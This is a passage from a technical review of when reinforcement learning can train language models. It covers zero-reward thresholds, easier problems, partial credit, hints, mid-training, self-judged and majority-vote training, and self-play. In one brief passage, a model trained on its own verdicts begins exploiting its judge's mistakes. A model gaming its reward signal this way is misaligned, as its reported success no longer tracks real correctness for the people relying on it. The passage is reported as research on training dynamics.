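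Qin and colleagues (2025), again as Qu describes their work, suggest that planning is a skill models often lack in mathematics. Reinforcement learning mainly made models better at carrying out solutions they already knew how to approach. On less familiar problems, weak planning limited what they could solve, no matter how well they performed the individual steps.

### What the parts alone buy

Training a model on separate skills, even with reinforcement learning, rarely teaches it to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) tested this on mathematics problems. After training on two skills separately, models often scored above 69 percent on each, but in almost all cases they failed when a problem needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but that training on the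 skills separately may not be enough for the combined tasks.

Models that already know the primitives need far fewer examples to produce their first complete solutions. In Qu's experiment, after 100 mixed examples and before any reinforcement learning, models that knew only F scored zero, while models that knew both operations scored between 5 and 55 percent. After 300 examples, the first group scored less than 1 percent and the second scored 19 to 96 percent. The second group had also had more training overall, which may account for some of the difference.

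A model that has a task's primitives can also apply what it learned about composition on other tasks. Yuan and colleagues tested their string-trained models on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basic skills for Countdown solved about 17 percent of three-number puzzles. Reinforcement learning on nested string functions raised this to 35 percent, although it included no Countdown puzzles. A model with the same string training but without the Countdown skills failed completely.

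A model that has all the component skills but produces no complete solutions can be close to a trainability threshold while its training curve looks the same as that of a model with none of the skills, because reinforcement learning on the full task gives both zero reward. The difference appears when a few worked examples of combining the skills, some easier problems, or practice at composition in another task lead to the first successes.

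## How easier problems, partial credit and demonstrations move the threshold

A run may earn no rewards because of the model or because of the training setup. Researchers can test which by keeping the model and changing the setup. They have added easier problems, given credit for partly correct answers, and supplied the beginnings of worked solutions. They have also trained the model further before reinforcement learning starts, which gets the model past the threshold but doesn't move the threshold itself.

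### Easier problems of the right kind

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested several remedies in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, using a puzzle about star graphs. A star graph has a center with several branches. The model reads a list of which nodes connect to which, then has to write out the path from the center to a named node at the tip of one branch. In the hard version, the center has ten branches of length ten. The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never solved one. (A model that could follow a randomly chosen branch to its tip would be right one time in ten, so this one evidently couldn't do that either.)

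They tried four algorithms. One was Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. The other three aim to learn more from sparse rewards:

- VinePPO scores each step of a solution by how much it changes the chance of success. It estimates that chance by completing the solution several times from just before the step and several times from just after.
- Progress Rewards does much the same, but a different model, called the prover, completes the solutions.
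- Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning rewards the model for getting at least one of *N* attempts right, which should encourage variety.

All four stayed at zero. Faulty code is an unlikely explanation, because they all worked on graphs with three branches of length three, which the model could solve about 20 percent of the time before training.

VinePPO scores each step by the change in the estimated chance of success. If none of the completed solutions is correct, that estimate is zero before and after every step, so every step scores zero. Progress Rewards fails in the same way when the prover is too weak. Prakash and Buvanesh therefore tried provers that could solve about 65 and 85 percent of the hard graphs. At least half of the step scores were then nonzero, but the model being trained still learned nothing useful and often repeated characters until it reached its length limit. They suspect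 that the provers were too different from the model. Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning was unstable because it puts a very large weight on failures when nearly every attempt fails.

Plain Dr. GRPO succeeded when half of the training problems were graphs with five branches of length five. Graphs with two branches of length five didn't help, and neither did graphs with five branches of length two. In both runs, the average reward leveled off at around 0.5, which is what a model gets for solving only the easy half.

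The model's written reasoning shows why. When trained on graphs with two branches, it learned to explore two and then commit to an answer. With branches of length two, it could look up the answer in the list of connections, so it never learned to backtrack. On graphs with five branches of length five, it has to follow a branch to the end, notice that it leads to the wrong node, and try another. The same procedure works for ten branches, and the prover that solved 65 percent of the hard graphs had trained only on these smaller ones.

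An equal mixture of all four kinds of graph also worked, so a developer may not need to know in advance which easier problems are useful. However, this result comes from one small model on one artificial task.

### Partial credit

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) got a model past a zero-reward barrier without adding easier problems. Their test suite, DELTA, includes coding puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about sorting robots by the strings of colored tape they carry. They invented a small programming language for the puzzles so that no model could have seen it in pretraining. A program can remove the first color from a string, in which case its next step depends on that color, or add a color to the end. In a family of puzzles called HAS, the program must accept robots whose tape contains a given pattern and reject the rest.

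The base model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, scored zero on HAS even with 128 attempts per puzzle. Sun and colleagues tried three reward schemes:

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 for passing every test, otherwise 0 | No progress |
| Share of tests passed | Rises for about 100 steps, then stalls, with fewer than 0.01 percent of programs passing every test |
| Share of tests passed as a warm-up, then 1 or 0 | Under 1 percent of programs pass every test for about 450 steps, then nearly all do |

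Partial credit probably stalls because a program can pass many tests without being close to correct. For example, a program that rejects every robot passes every test where rejection is correct. The warm-up was still useful because it made complete solutions just common enough to find. At a success rate of 0.01 percent, 450 steps would produce about 35 of them. After the switch, only complete solutions earned a reward.

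Sun and colleagues call the late jump grokking. A run of 1,000 steps took about three days on 16 high-end GPUs, so the plateau lasted more than a day. They saw the same pattern when they trained a 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model on HAS, and Qwen on another Manufactoria family and on programs that simulate bouncing balls. In the other Manufactoria run, performance collapsed as training continued after the jump.

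Saving successful programs and adding them to later batches could shorten the plateau, but the model improved more slowly after the jump. A short warm-up also made training faster and steadier on puzzles that the base model could occasionally solve.

Easier puzzles could replace the warm-up, but again they had to be the right ones. After some basic practice, one copy of the model trained on REGEX puzzles, which involve matching patterns in the tape. Another trained on COMPR puzzles, which involve reading the tape as a binary number and comparing it with a threshold. The two families are about equally hard, but the first copy mastered HAS, while the second never got beyond a low pass rate. HAS also involves finding patterns, so the difference seems to have come from the method each copy practiced.

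The warm-up doesn't always work. On a harder family called PREPEND, the share of tests passed rose a little and then stalled, and no program passed all the tests.

### The gap between difficulty levels

Training sets usually contain problems of varying difficulty. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes when a model trained on such a mixture will progress from easier to harder problems without anyone ordering them by difficulty.

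In their theoretical task, each problem gives a starting state and a list of $L$ moves, and the answer is the state after all the moves. The model is a one-layer transformer that can already carry out any single move almost perfectly, so it is in something like the composition-limited regime. It has to learn which move to look up at each step, and the reward depends only on the final state.

At first, the model's attention (the mechanism that weighs different parts of the prompt) spreads evenly over the list, so each move gets a weight of $1/L$. When the list is short, the right move has enough influence for reinforcement learning to work. Once the list is longer than a *critical horizon*, the right move has so little influence that the model's answers are almost random. Huang and colleagues prove that the learning signal then shrinks exponentially with $L$. A random answer is occasionally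 right, but this gives the model almost no information about which move to look up. Supervised fine-tuning can get past the critical horizon because it provides every intermediate state.

Once the model starts to find the right moves, the signal from problems of length $L$ is proportional to

$$\Delta^L(1-\Delta)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the probability of the right next state minus that of an unrelated one. The first factor is roughly the success rate, and the second is the room left for improvement. Some values, treating $\Delta$ as the same for every length:

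| $\Delta$ | 5 moves | 15 moves | 45 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.000015 | About $10^{-14}$ |
| 0.8 | 0.066 | 0.0070 | 0.0000087 |
| 0.95 | 0.039 | 0.023 | 0.0050 |

At 0.5, almost all the learning comes from the shortest problems. Training on them raises $\Delta$ until the 15-move problems start to contribute, and these help raise it until the 45-move problems contribute too. Without the middle level, the model would have to rely on the shortest problems, whose signal fades as the model masters them.

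The gap is wider in the full analysis because a longer list spreads attention over more moves. A model that puts 90 percent of its attention on the right move in a list of five would put 72 percent on it in a list of 15 and 51 percent in a list of 35.

Huang and colleagues consider mixtures of problems in which each length is $R$ times the one before. With a moderate $R$, such as 2 or 3, the model starts to make progress on one length while it is still improving on the previous one. With a very large $R$, it masters one length, makes almost no progress on the next for a long time, and then improves rapidly. In theory, this plateau eventually ends because the shorter problems keep sharpening the model's attention slightly even after their scores look perfect. In practice, the training budget may run out first. In a small experiment with 96 states, the model progressed steadily when trained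 on lengths 5, 15 and 45, but when it was trained on lengths 5 and 35, its scores on the longer problems stayed near zero throughout.

They also trained ordinary language models to multiply, rewarding only exactly correct products. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored above 90 percent within 100 steps when trained on only three-digit or only four-digit numbers. On five-digit numbers alone, it stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps. The larger Qwen3-4B-Base learned from four-, five- or six-digit numbers alone, and the skill carried over to numbers with up to nine digits.

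The smaller model then trained on mixtures of problem lengths. When the mixture included every length from three to nine digits, accuracy improved at one length after another, and even nine-digit accuracy rose noticeably. With only three, six and nine digits, six-digit accuracy improved only after a long plateau, and nine-digit accuracy stayed at zero. Extra practice on nine-digit problems can't explain the difference, because they made up only a seventh of the full mixture, compared with a third of the sparse one.

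The larger model showed the same contrast between a mixture of 4-, 6- and 10-digit problems and one of 4-, 10- and 18-digit problems. This comparison is less clean because 18-digit multiplication is much harder than 10-digit multiplication, regardless of the mixture.

The main limitation of the theory is that its problems differ only in length. Hard problems in mathematics may need ideas that the easy ones don't involve.

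### Interference and hints

Adding easier problems can limit how much a model improves on hard ones. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 256 mathematics problems that it had failed in all 128 attempts, either alone or mixed with 256 problems that it solved about 30 percent of the time. With the mixture, the model improved faster on the hard problems at first but then leveled off below what it reached by training on them alone. Mixing in still easier problems gave worse results.

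Qu and colleagues attribute this to *ray interference*, in which training keeps improving the model on problems where it already earns rewards, at the expense of problems where it earns none. In a test with one easy and one hard problem, an unrelated easy problem greatly slowed learning on the hard one, and a closely related one slowed it less. That fits the results on the star graphs and the HAS puzzles, where easier problems helped only if they required the same procedure. Competition problems are all mathematics but often have little else in common.

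Entropy bonuses, looser clipping and a reward for pass@k didn't help either. Giving the model the beginning of a human-written solution did help. For each problem, Qu and colleagues looked for the shortest opening from which the base model could reach the right answer at least once. They then trained the model on equal numbers of problems with and without these openings, and it learned to solve more of the hard problems unaided.

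Qu and colleagues suggest that practice with a hint helps the model solve problems without one because the model often goes back over the hint as it reasons, and so learns to continue from points it could also reach by itself. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or refer to anything in the hint. It did better on problems with hints but worse on the same problems without them.

In *Off-Context GRPO* (2026), giving the model a complete solution prefix as a hint raised the average reward on hard problems from 0.091 to 0.790. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) recommends choosing the hint length so that the model succeeds about half the time, which gives GRPO the strongest training signal.

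*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the hint as the model improves. If every attempt at a problem fails, the hint includes a little more of the reference solution on the next pass through the data, and if any attempt succeeds, it includes a little less. When a hinted attempt succeeds after all the unaided ones have failed, the method trains the model to produce that answer from the original question alone.

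In a simplified setting with two possible responses, Phan and colleagues prove that, with hints, learning time grows like $\log(1/p)$ instead of $1/p$, where $p$ is the initial success rate. For a success rate of one in a million, $1/p$ is a million and the logarithm is about 14. The result assumes that a strong enough hint always gives the model a fair chance of success, and a model too weak to use the hint would still fail to learn.

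### Demonstrations and mid-training

Deng and colleagues reward the model for each step, so it can earn reward without reaching a correct answer. They split worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1 into numbered steps. The model sees the problem and the steps so far, reasons about them, and writes the next step. The reward is the textual similarity between that step and DeepSeek-R1's, from 0 to 1, or −1 if the format is wrong. The reasoning isn't scored, so the model can think in its own way.

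These are the average scores of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on four mathematics benchmarks after different kinds of training on the same roughly 1,000 problems:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6 |
| SFT on the expert's full reasoning | 16.6 |
| RLVR | 24.5 |
| Step-by-step rewards | 27.6 |
| Step-by-step rewards, then RLVR | 28.3 |

Training the model to copy the expert's reasoning word for word made it worse, but rewarding it for matching individual steps in solutions from the same source helped. The gains are small, and on two of the benchmarks one more correct answer changes the score by 3.3 points. RLVR added only 0.7 points after the training with step-by-step rewards, so there is little sign that this training had brought the model past a threshold for RLVR. More likely, step-by-step rewards work on models that are too weak for RLVR.

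Deng and colleagues also applied the method to software repair, using 5,000 solutions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. After training, a 7-billion-parameter model fixed 8.6 percent of real programming issues, up from 3.2 percent. Another model, conventionally fine-tuned from the same base, fixed 4.2 percent, but it predates those solutions and so must have been trained on other data.

*OctoThinker* provides better evidence that earlier training can prepare a model for RLVR. It compares Llama-3.2-3B with Qwen2.5-3B under identical reinforcement learning. The Qwen model improved substantially, while the Llama model gained little and got worse at grade-school word problems. It tended to give its final answer first and then repeat itself until it reached the length limit.

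The researchers gave Llama 20 billion tokens of mid-training on different collections of mathematical web pages. Two of these, MegaMath-Web-Pro and FineMath-4plus, improved the model by fairly similar amounts before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning then brought large gains to the model trained on MegaMath-Web-Pro, but only marginal gains to the one trained on FineMath-4plus, where the repetition remained. In a longer run, checkpoints after 70 and 100 billion tokens scored about the same at first, but the later one did better after reinforcement learning. As in the OLMo-2 experiments, the starting score did not reflect everything that mattered for training.

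Examples of long written-out reasoning helped further but made training unstable. To stabilize it, the researchers changed the prompt and raised the maximum answer length in stages, from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens. Their final recipe used 220 billion tokens of mid-training. After the same reinforcement learning, one of the resulting Llama models performed about as well as Qwen2.5-3B.

So Llama's earlier failure didn't come from its size or architecture. Mid-training raised its MATH-500 score from 7.4 to 25.8 percent before any reinforcement learning, and the mid-training data included reasoning by DeepSeek's models. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of knowing more mathematics from the effect of learning to reason before answering.

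### What a failed run establishes

A threshold applies to one combination of method, problems and budget, so a failed run doesn't rule out other combinations. To argue that a model can't learn a task by reinforcement learning at all, researchers would have to try a range of combinations, and few experiments cover such a range. Even for the PREPEND puzzles, where partial credit failed, training on a related family of easier puzzles might have worked.

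None of these methods works from nothing, however:

| Method | What the model must already do | What the developer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Easier problems | Solve some problems that require the same procedure | Such problems, without large gaps in difficulty |
| Partial credit | Produce partly correct answers that can lead to complete ones | A way to score them, such as test cases |
| Hints | Follow instructions, build on a partial solution and reconsider earlier steps | Correct solutions, or at least their beginnings |
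| Step-by-step rewards | Follow instructions well enough to write coherent steps | Expert solutions that divide into clear steps |
| Mid-training | Learn from the text by next-token prediction | Billions of tokens of suitable text |

The developer's side of the table matters most for problems that nobody has solved. These problems have no hints or expert steps of their own, so the developer can only use easier related problems, partial credit, and training on whatever people or stronger models have already written.

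## The ability to judge one's own answers

A model can grade its own attempts or take a vote among them when a problem has no verifier, test cases or expert solution. Training then nearly always has something to reinforce, because some answer gets the best grade or the most votes. A correct verifier can also reinforce a bad method, but self-judged training can reinforce wrong answers too. A model that is too weak for self-judged training may therefore get worse, not just fail to improve.

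### Filtering answers

Suppose a model trains only on the answers it judges to be right. A share $p$ of all its answers really are right, and it accepts right answers at rate $t$ and wrong ones at rate $f$. The right answers it keeps make up $pt$ of the total, and the wrong ones $(1-p)f$, so the share of kept answers that are right is

$$p' = \frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f}$$

Subtracting $p$ gives the improvement from filtering:

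$$p'-p = \frac{p(1-p)(t-f)}{pt+(1-p)f}$$

This is positive only if $t$ is greater than $f$. Filtering multiplies the odds of a right answer by $t/f$, much as keeping only successes multiplied the odds of a skill by the task-advantage ratio. Here are three judges for a model that is right 30 percent of the time:

| $t$ | $f$ | Right and kept | Wrong and kept | Share of kept answers that are right |
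|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 46% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 26% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 30% |

The judges in the first and last rows are both correct 66 percent of the time, but the last one reaches that accuracy only by rejecting nearly everything, and its filtering achieves nothing. A judge's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can learn from it.

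Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, express the generation-verification gap as a formula that also covers judges that give graded scores:

$$\text{gap}(M) = J(M_w) - J(M)$$

Here $J(M)$ is the model's average score on the task, and $M_w$ is the same model with each of its answers reweighted according to its own judgment. The reweighting happens separately for each problem, so the judgments help only if they separate right answers from wrong ones on the same problem. Suppose a model is right 90 percent of the time on half of the problems and 10 percent on the other half, and accepts every answer to the easy ones and none to the hard ones. Over all problems together, $t$ is 0.9 and $f$ is 0.1, but only because the judgments separate easy problems from hard ones. The model can't learn from them which answer to a given problem to prefer.

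### Voting

A model can also treat its most common answer as the correct one. If there are only two possible answers and each attempt is right with probability $q$, a vote among 15 independent attempts picks the right one with probability

$$\sum_{k=8}^{15}\binom{15}{k}q^k(1-q)^{15-k}$$

Majority voting raises an accuracy of 60 percent to 79 percent and lowers one of 40 percent to 21 percent. With 101 votes, the results are about 98 and 2 percent. Adding votes increases accuracy if it starts above 50 percent and reduces it if it starts below.

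When many answers are possible, the right one only has to be the most common to win a vote among a model's attempts. If a model is right 30 percent of the time and its mistakes are all different, the vote can still pick the right answer nearly every time. The share of attempts that agree also helps predict whether the chosen answer is right. In one model trained by *RESTRAIN* (2025), a method that gives less weight to uncertain votes, the chance that the most common answer was right fell almost linearly as fewer attempts agreed on it.

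Training on the vote pushes each problem toward one answer. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proves that the model ends up always giving its initial majority answer, if that answer stays in the majority and every update makes it more likely. When two answers start out nearly tied, chance decides between them. In a simulated example with groups of eight in *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026), the runner-up wins 30 percent of the time. Hwang, Park and colleagues also trained real models on multiple-choice questions. In the runs they continued for 300 steps, one answer reached a probability of 95 percent on 1,792 questions, and none of those questions later switched to another answer.

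GRPO makes a minority answer especially hard to recover. *JURY-RL* (2026) shows that the penalty for disagreeing grows without limit as the majority's share grows. If 15 of 16 attempts agree, each of the 15 gets an advantage of 0.26 and the other gets −3.87, even if it is the only correct one.

### Early work on self-correction

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI models of several sizes on criticisms people wrote of text summaries. Larger models were better at criticizing their own summaries, although those summaries were harder to fault. Larger models also improved their summaries by revising them, but small ones didn't. In the same year, Anthropic's Constitutional AI had a model criticize and revise its own answers using a list of written principles, then used a model's comparisons of answers as a training signal.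 It was mainly meant to make answers less harmful, not to improve reasoning.

Results on reasoning were discouraging. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023; a different Huang from the mixed-difficulty study) asked models to review their answers and try again. GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school math problems fell from 95.5 percent to 91.5 after one round and 89.0 after two. Earlier studies had reported gains, but they used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. With that help, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5 percent.

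Revision has a stricter condition than filtering. If it spoils a share $c$ of right answers and repairs a share $r$ of wrong ones, it helps only when

$$(1-p)\,r > p\,c$$

A model that is already right 95.5 percent of the time can gain at most 4.5 points. If it changes 5 percent of its right answers to wrong ones, it loses 4.8 points. So GPT-4's decline doesn't prove that it couldn't judge its own answers. A high starting score doesn't explain GPT-3.5's decline on a test of common sense, where one round of revision cut its accuracy from 75.8 to 38.1 percent. The wrong options in that test often looked plausible, and Huang and colleagues suspect that being asked to reconsider pushed the model toward another option.

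Song and colleagues then measured the gap directly. Models from several families answered each math problem 128 times and judged every answer once. Qwen-1.5 0.5B, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B had a gap of zero or less with nearly every judging method, although they could solve some of the problems. One exception was Qwen-2 0.5B, which gained 3.4 points with a multiple-choice judgment. For the more reliable judging methods, the gap as a share of the room for improvement grew steadily with pretraining compute. When one model judged another's answers, the gap was larger for stronger judges and smaller for stronger answering models, whose mistakes are harder to spot.

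Most of this work tested how well models could use their judgments while answering. More recent experiments train models on those judgments. Through reinforcement learning, many models now also learn to check their work as they write, so the 2023 results describe current systems poorly.

### Label-free training from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters

Roy, Hajimirsadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning*, compared label-free reinforcement learning with ordinary GRPO on four sizes of Qwen2.5 model. One label-free method rewarded the majority answer. Another, called Intuitor, rewarded the model for being confident about each token. These are the scores on MATH-500, in percent:

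| Parameters | Before training | Correct answers | Majority vote | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.4 | 33.8 | 0.0 | 20.8 |
| 1.5 billion | 3.8 | 57.4 | 53.6 | 47.0 |
| 3 billion | 54.2 | 64.4 | 63.8 | 59.6 |
| 7 billion | 58.2 | 73.8 | 73.6 | 72.2 |

The three larger models learned nearly as well from their own votes as from an answer key. The smallest model learned from the answer key but collapsed completely when it trained on its own votes, so training on votes had a higher threshold than training on the answer key.

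Roy and colleagues found that early in training, the smallest model's groups often contained no right answer. Such a group produces no update with a verifier, but a vote rewards its most common wrong answer. If two of eight wrong answers happen to agree, each gets an advantage of 1.73 and the other six get −0.58, which trains the model to repeat the mistake.

The 1.5-billion-parameter model started far below the 0.5-billion one, which would have suggested the opposite result. But the larger model already solved 55 percent of grade-school problems, so its 3.8 percent on MATH-500 probably reflects how it presented its answers more than its mathematical ability.

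The smallest model's failure also depended on how hard the problems were. It did much better when it trained only on the easiest two of five difficulty levels, and it nearly collapsed once the training set included the fourth. A modified method started with easy problems, added some synthetic ones, and ignored groups in which no two answers agreed. It brought the model to 32.8 percent, almost as high as training on correct answers did. The improvement did not extend to a multiple-choice science test, where the same model fell from 28.8 to 22.7 percent and guessing gives about 25.

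All four models belong to the Qwen family, and a related Qwen model improved at mathematics even when trained with random rewards. Some of the gains in the larger models may therefore have depended little on whether the votes were right.

### Wrong votes that cancel out

Because every problem in a batch changes the same parameters, voting may help even where the majority is wrong, which the calculation for a single problem seems to rule out. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) measured how votes change the combined update in five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The update from votes pointed in the same direction as the update from correct answers, within measurement error.

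Training on majority votes can make right answers more likely even on problems where the majority is wrong, because a problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on it. Updates from right votes tend to move the parameters in a common direction, while updates from wrong votes move them in unrelated directions and largely cancel out. In one batch, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer, and Wilson and colleagues estimate that the combined update still made right answers more likely on 82 percent of those problems.

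Labeling errors change the expected direction of the update when they have something in common. Reversing 20 percent of the correct labels at random left that direction unchanged. Reversing the same share by a rule based on length, which marked long right answers as wrong and short wrong ones as right, lowered the similarity to the correct update to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means an unrelated one. When 31 percent were reversed this way, the similarity was slightly negative.

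This doesn't help a very weak model. The comparison left out groups in which every answer was wrong, because the correct update for those groups is zero and so has no direction. With a weak model, such groups can make up most of the batch. A weak model's mistakes may also have more in common, for example if it tends to stop early.

Training on votes can move a model in a good direction at each step and still produce a worse final result than training on correct answers. After 20 steps of training on correct answers, a 4-billion-parameter model's majority answer was right on 84.5 percent of MATH-500 problems, up from 74.7 percent. Training on votes raised it only to 77.2 percent.

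### A model as its own critic

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, tested explicit judgments instead of votes. They used logic puzzles about people who either always tell the truth or always lie, which get harder with more people. A Gemma 3 model wrote eight answers to each puzzle and judged each answer 16 times. An answer counted as good or bad only if a large enough share of the judgments agreed, and the model then trained on pairs of good and bad answers. In a second version, the model criticized and revised its answers, and each pair consisted of the answers before and after a successful correction.

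Training used puzzles with two or three people, and the test had up to eight. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the best of four settings for the judging method:

| Parameters | Before training | Judging | Judging and revising | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 7.8 | 8.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 |
| 4 billion | 31.0 | 40.7 | 42.2 | 46.6 |
| 12 billion | 47.5 | 51.1 | 52.8 | 53.6 |

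Revision gave the largest model 87 percent of the improvement that correct labels did, and the middle-sized model 72 percent. Revision did not improve the smallest model. Judging alone helped it in only one of the four settings and lowered its accuracy to between 5.6 and 6.5 percent in the other three.

The judges' acceptance rates fit this pattern. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers per model, the 4-billion-parameter model accepted 26 right and 21 wrong ones, so $t$ was 0.52 and $f$ was 0.42. The 1-billion model accepted 16 and 15, or 0.32 and 0.30. Because training uses pairs, rejections matter as well. A pair teaches the right lesson when the accepted answer is right and the rejected one wrong, and the opposite lesson when it is the other way round. If the judgments are independent, the ratio of good lessons to bad ones is

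$$\frac{t(1-f)}{f(1-t)}$$

This is about 1.5 for the 4-billion model and 1.1 for the 1-billion one. But with only 50 answers of each kind, the measured difference between $t$ and $f$ is within sampling error for both models.

In 100 attempts by the 4-billion-parameter model, one round of revision corrected 27 wrong answers and made 12 right answers wrong. The 1-billion-parameter model made nearly as many right answers wrong as it corrected, especially on harder puzzles.

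Qi and colleagues suggest that a model needs about 30 percent accuracy on these puzzles before its judgments are useful. Their evidence comes from three model sizes in one family, which is too little to establish such a figure. One of their results also counts against a sharp limit, since Qwen2.5-7B started at 17.3 percent and still rose to 19.4 without correct labels, though it reached 30.6 with them. They note that other researchers have improved models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters without outside labels, so the minimum probably depends on the task and the model family.

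On open-ended tasks, *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) found gains that rose steadily with size and no failure at the bottom. The method has a model compare its own answers in pairs. After training, a 0.6-billion-parameter model won 54.6 percent of comparisons with its earlier self, and a 14-billion one won 75.2 percent. (No improvement would be 50 percent.)

### Easy and hard things to judge

A solution that is easy to check in principle may still be hard for a particular model to check. Checking a completed sudoku grid only requires looking for repeated digits. Yet on four-by-four puzzles, Song and colleagues found that filtering a model's answers by its own judgment helped substantially only in models with at least 70 billion parameters. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8 percent of the puzzles, and filtering added 17 points. The 7-billion version gained nothing, although filtering had clearly helped it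 in mathematics. Song and colleagues suspect that pretraining data contains many examples of people checking mathematics but few of people checking sudoku.

On trivia, the gap was below one point at every size, which seems natural, since a model that doesn't know a fact has no way to work it out. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) report an apparently contradictory result in *The Future of Facts*. They taught eight models invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and tested them throughout training. The models learned to recognize a correct statement before they could produce the answer. When training moved on to unrelated facts, they also lost the ability to produce the answer before they lost the ability to recognize it.

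The two results are compatible. Recognition has an advantage only when a fact has appeared in training often enough for the model to recognize it but not often enough for the model to recall it. A general trivia test mixes such facts with ones the model can already recall or can't yet recognize. The tests also differ in that Davidson and colleagues showed the model a correct answer, while Song and colleagues had it choose among its own answers, where recognition can't help if none is correct.

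The models also had trouble judging answers when facts changed. After training on a new answer to an old question, they gave the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. A model that does this can't use its own judgment to filter out any outdated answers it still produces.

### Gains that fade

Each repetition of the process brings a smaller gain. Song and colleagues put Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters through several rounds of filtering and fine-tuning, and the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for every size. In the logic puzzles, the 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 31.0 percent to 40.7, 43.3 and 44.1 percent over three rounds of self-judged training. When Qi and colleagues used correct labels in the third round instead, it reached 52.6 percent. The share of puzzles the model could solve at least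 once in 32 attempts barely changed with self-judged training, from 78.0 percent to 78.8, so the training mostly amplified abilities the model already had.

A simple calculation shows why this happens. Suppose a model starts at 30 percent accuracy and the judge has $t$ = 0.8 and $f$ = 0.4. If the judge's mistakes are random, each round doubles the odds of a right answer, and accuracy rises from 30 to 46, 63 and then 77 percent. If the judge instead always accepts the same 40 percent of wrong answers and always rejects the same 20 percent of right ones, the first round still raises accuracy to 46 percent. After that, the model produces only answers that the judge accepts, so further filtering removes nothing and accuracy stays at 46 percent. Real judges presumably make both random and consistent mistakes, the latter because the model that judges an answer has the same misconceptions as the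 one that wrote it.

Continued reinforcement learning can make a model less accurate. He and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, rewarding answers that matched the model's majority vote worked as well as rewarding correct answers, or better. Later, agreement kept rising while accuracy fell. Careful tuning delayed the collapse to about step 1,000 but didn't prevent it. Some rewards for confidence also failed, one by producing ever shorter answers and others by producing repetition. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in programming, where training on confidence helps early but later risks reinforcing incorrect programs.

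How soon the rewards became inaccurate depended heavily on the base model. With voting, almost none of the rewards were correct by step 40 for Llama-3.1-8B and by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. For a Qwen model of the same size that had already been fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's answers, more than 80 percent were still correct when the run ended.

Performance stayed stable for 600 steps with training sets of 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with sets of 512 or more. In one test, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the majority answer was nearly always wrong. The model settled on wrong answers to those problems but still improved on two mathematics competitions. The researchers think that such a small set changes the model too little to damage its general abilities.

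### Teaching a model to judge

Since poor judgment is the obstacle, developers can train models to judge better. Saunders and colleagues did this using criticisms written by people, and in 2024 Kumar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach models to correct their own answers. Training a model using its own judgments can also improve its judgment as a side effect. Before one round of this training on the logic puzzles, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model accepted 26 of 50 right answers and 21 of 50 wrong ones. Afterward, it accepted 31 of the right answers and 9 of the wrong ones. The 1-billion-parameter model's judgment improved much less.

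He and colleagues tried self-judgment on Countdown, where checking a solution takes only some arithmetic. The model attempted a puzzle, then answered a separate prompt asking whether its solution was correct, and that verdict served as the reward. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the model began to exploit its judge's mistakes. Their accuracy then recovered, and the true success rate kept rising.

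Earlier training made a large difference here too. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model improved with only one of two wordings of the judging prompt, while the version already trained to follow instructions improved with both, from just above 60 percent to more than 80 percent.

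## The ability to generate useful problems and opponents

Training on a model's own judgments still requires a supply of problems. In self-play, the model also generates the problems or acts as its own opponent. In some board games, self-play works even for a player that starts with random moves, but language models need some competence first.

### Why games can start from nothing

When two copies of a player of any skill level alternate who goes first in a game without draws, each wins half the time. A group of 16 such games contains both wins and losses 99.997 percent of the time, so self-play has no zero-reward barrier. A beginner who played only against a champion would lose every game and learn nothing from the results.

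DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) started with random moves and was given only the rules of Go. After three days of self-play, it won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaZero then used the same approach for chess and shogi. Both programs searched ahead before each move, which gave the network better moves to imitate than its own first guesses. The rules determined which moves were legal, when the game ended and who had won, however well the program played.

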